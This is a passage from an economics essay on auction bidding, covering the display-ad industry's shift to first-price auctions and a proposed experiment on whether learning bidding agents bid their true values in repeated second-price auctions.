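The experiment shows that long experience in real auctions does not reliably teach people the dominant bid. It is weaker evidence that experience removes the bias toward overbidding, because people who trade heavily on eBay may differ from laboratory subjects in other ways. People trading on eBay also aren't told exactly what an item is worth to them, so they may never have practiced the task in the experiment.

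### Display advertising moves to first-price auctions

Display ad exchanges generally used second-price auctions in 2014, according to Varian and Harris. AdExchanger's *Google Switches To First-Price Auction* reports that other exchanges began testing or adopting first-price rules in 2017 and that Google's was the last major exchange to switch. Google announced the change in March 2019. By December 16, all of its Ad Exchange traffic used first-price auctions, according to its release notes (Google, 2019).

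Even the old system was only partly a second-price auction. As Blustein (2019) describes in *Google joins rest of major exchanges in move to first-price auction*, one group of buyers first competed in a second-price auction. The winning price then went into a first-price auction against the publisher's other ad campaigns and bids from other exchanges. A buyer could win the first stage and still lose the ad space, so theorems about a single second-price auction described only part of the process.

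Since the change, results on truthful bidding no longer apply to display ads, because truthful bids earn nothing when winners pay their own bids. The results may still matter earlier, when advertisers tell their software what a click is worth. Kolumbus and Nisan found that users gain no lasting advantage by misreporting their values to agents that bid in first-price auctions for a single item.

Other markets kept their auction rules. Cox (2019) wrote for Google in *Simplifying programmatic* that the change covered display and video ads sold through Ad Manager and would not affect Google Search or YouTube. Google's search ads used the generalized second-price rule in 2014, so truthful bidding was not a dominant strategy there either. Of the large platforms that Varian and Harris list, that leaves Facebook, which used Vickrey-Clarke-Groves pricing at the time.

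Google's tests of first-price auctions give a little indirect evidence about bids under the earlier second-price rules. Bigler (2019), in *Rolling out first price auctions to Google Ad Manager partners*, reports that first-price auctions had a neutral to positive effect on publishers' total revenue on average. If low bids had typically cut second-price revenue nearly in half, as in Kolumbus and Nisan's two-bidder simulations, the change should have raised revenue a great deal. This suggests such large losses were not common. But the result can't show whether individual bidders were truthful, because display auctions often have many bidders with changing values, and some buyers may not have fully adjusted their bids during a test lasting a few months.

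### A direct test of the fixed-values prediction

None of these studies combines known, fixed values with learning algorithms that bid repeatedly in a second-price auction. A platform that supplies bidding agents could run such a study, because it would have each user's reported value and every bid the agent made. Even if a user reported a false value, the platform could still test whether the agent learns to bid the value it was given, because the agent treats the report as true.

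The test should pair the same two agents over millions of auctions and compare the steady loser's bids with its reported value. If the values are 1 and 0.5 and the agents use multiplicative weights, the earlier calculation predicts the loser's bids will average between 53% and 57% of its value. If the agents' values change every round, Feng and colleagues' theorem suggests bids should come close to 100% of value, given enough exploration. With more than two agents, the platform would have to examine each loser's bids rather than the price, because the highest of many random losing bids can be close to the losers' value.

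The platform could also test why losers underbid by using the staircase auction in a random 10% of rounds for half of the pairs. If losers underbid because rival bids no longer give them any evidence, their bids should rise in those pairs and stay low in the others. At a learning rate of 0.001, a clear difference should appear within about four million auctions, or 67 minutes at a thousand auctions a second.
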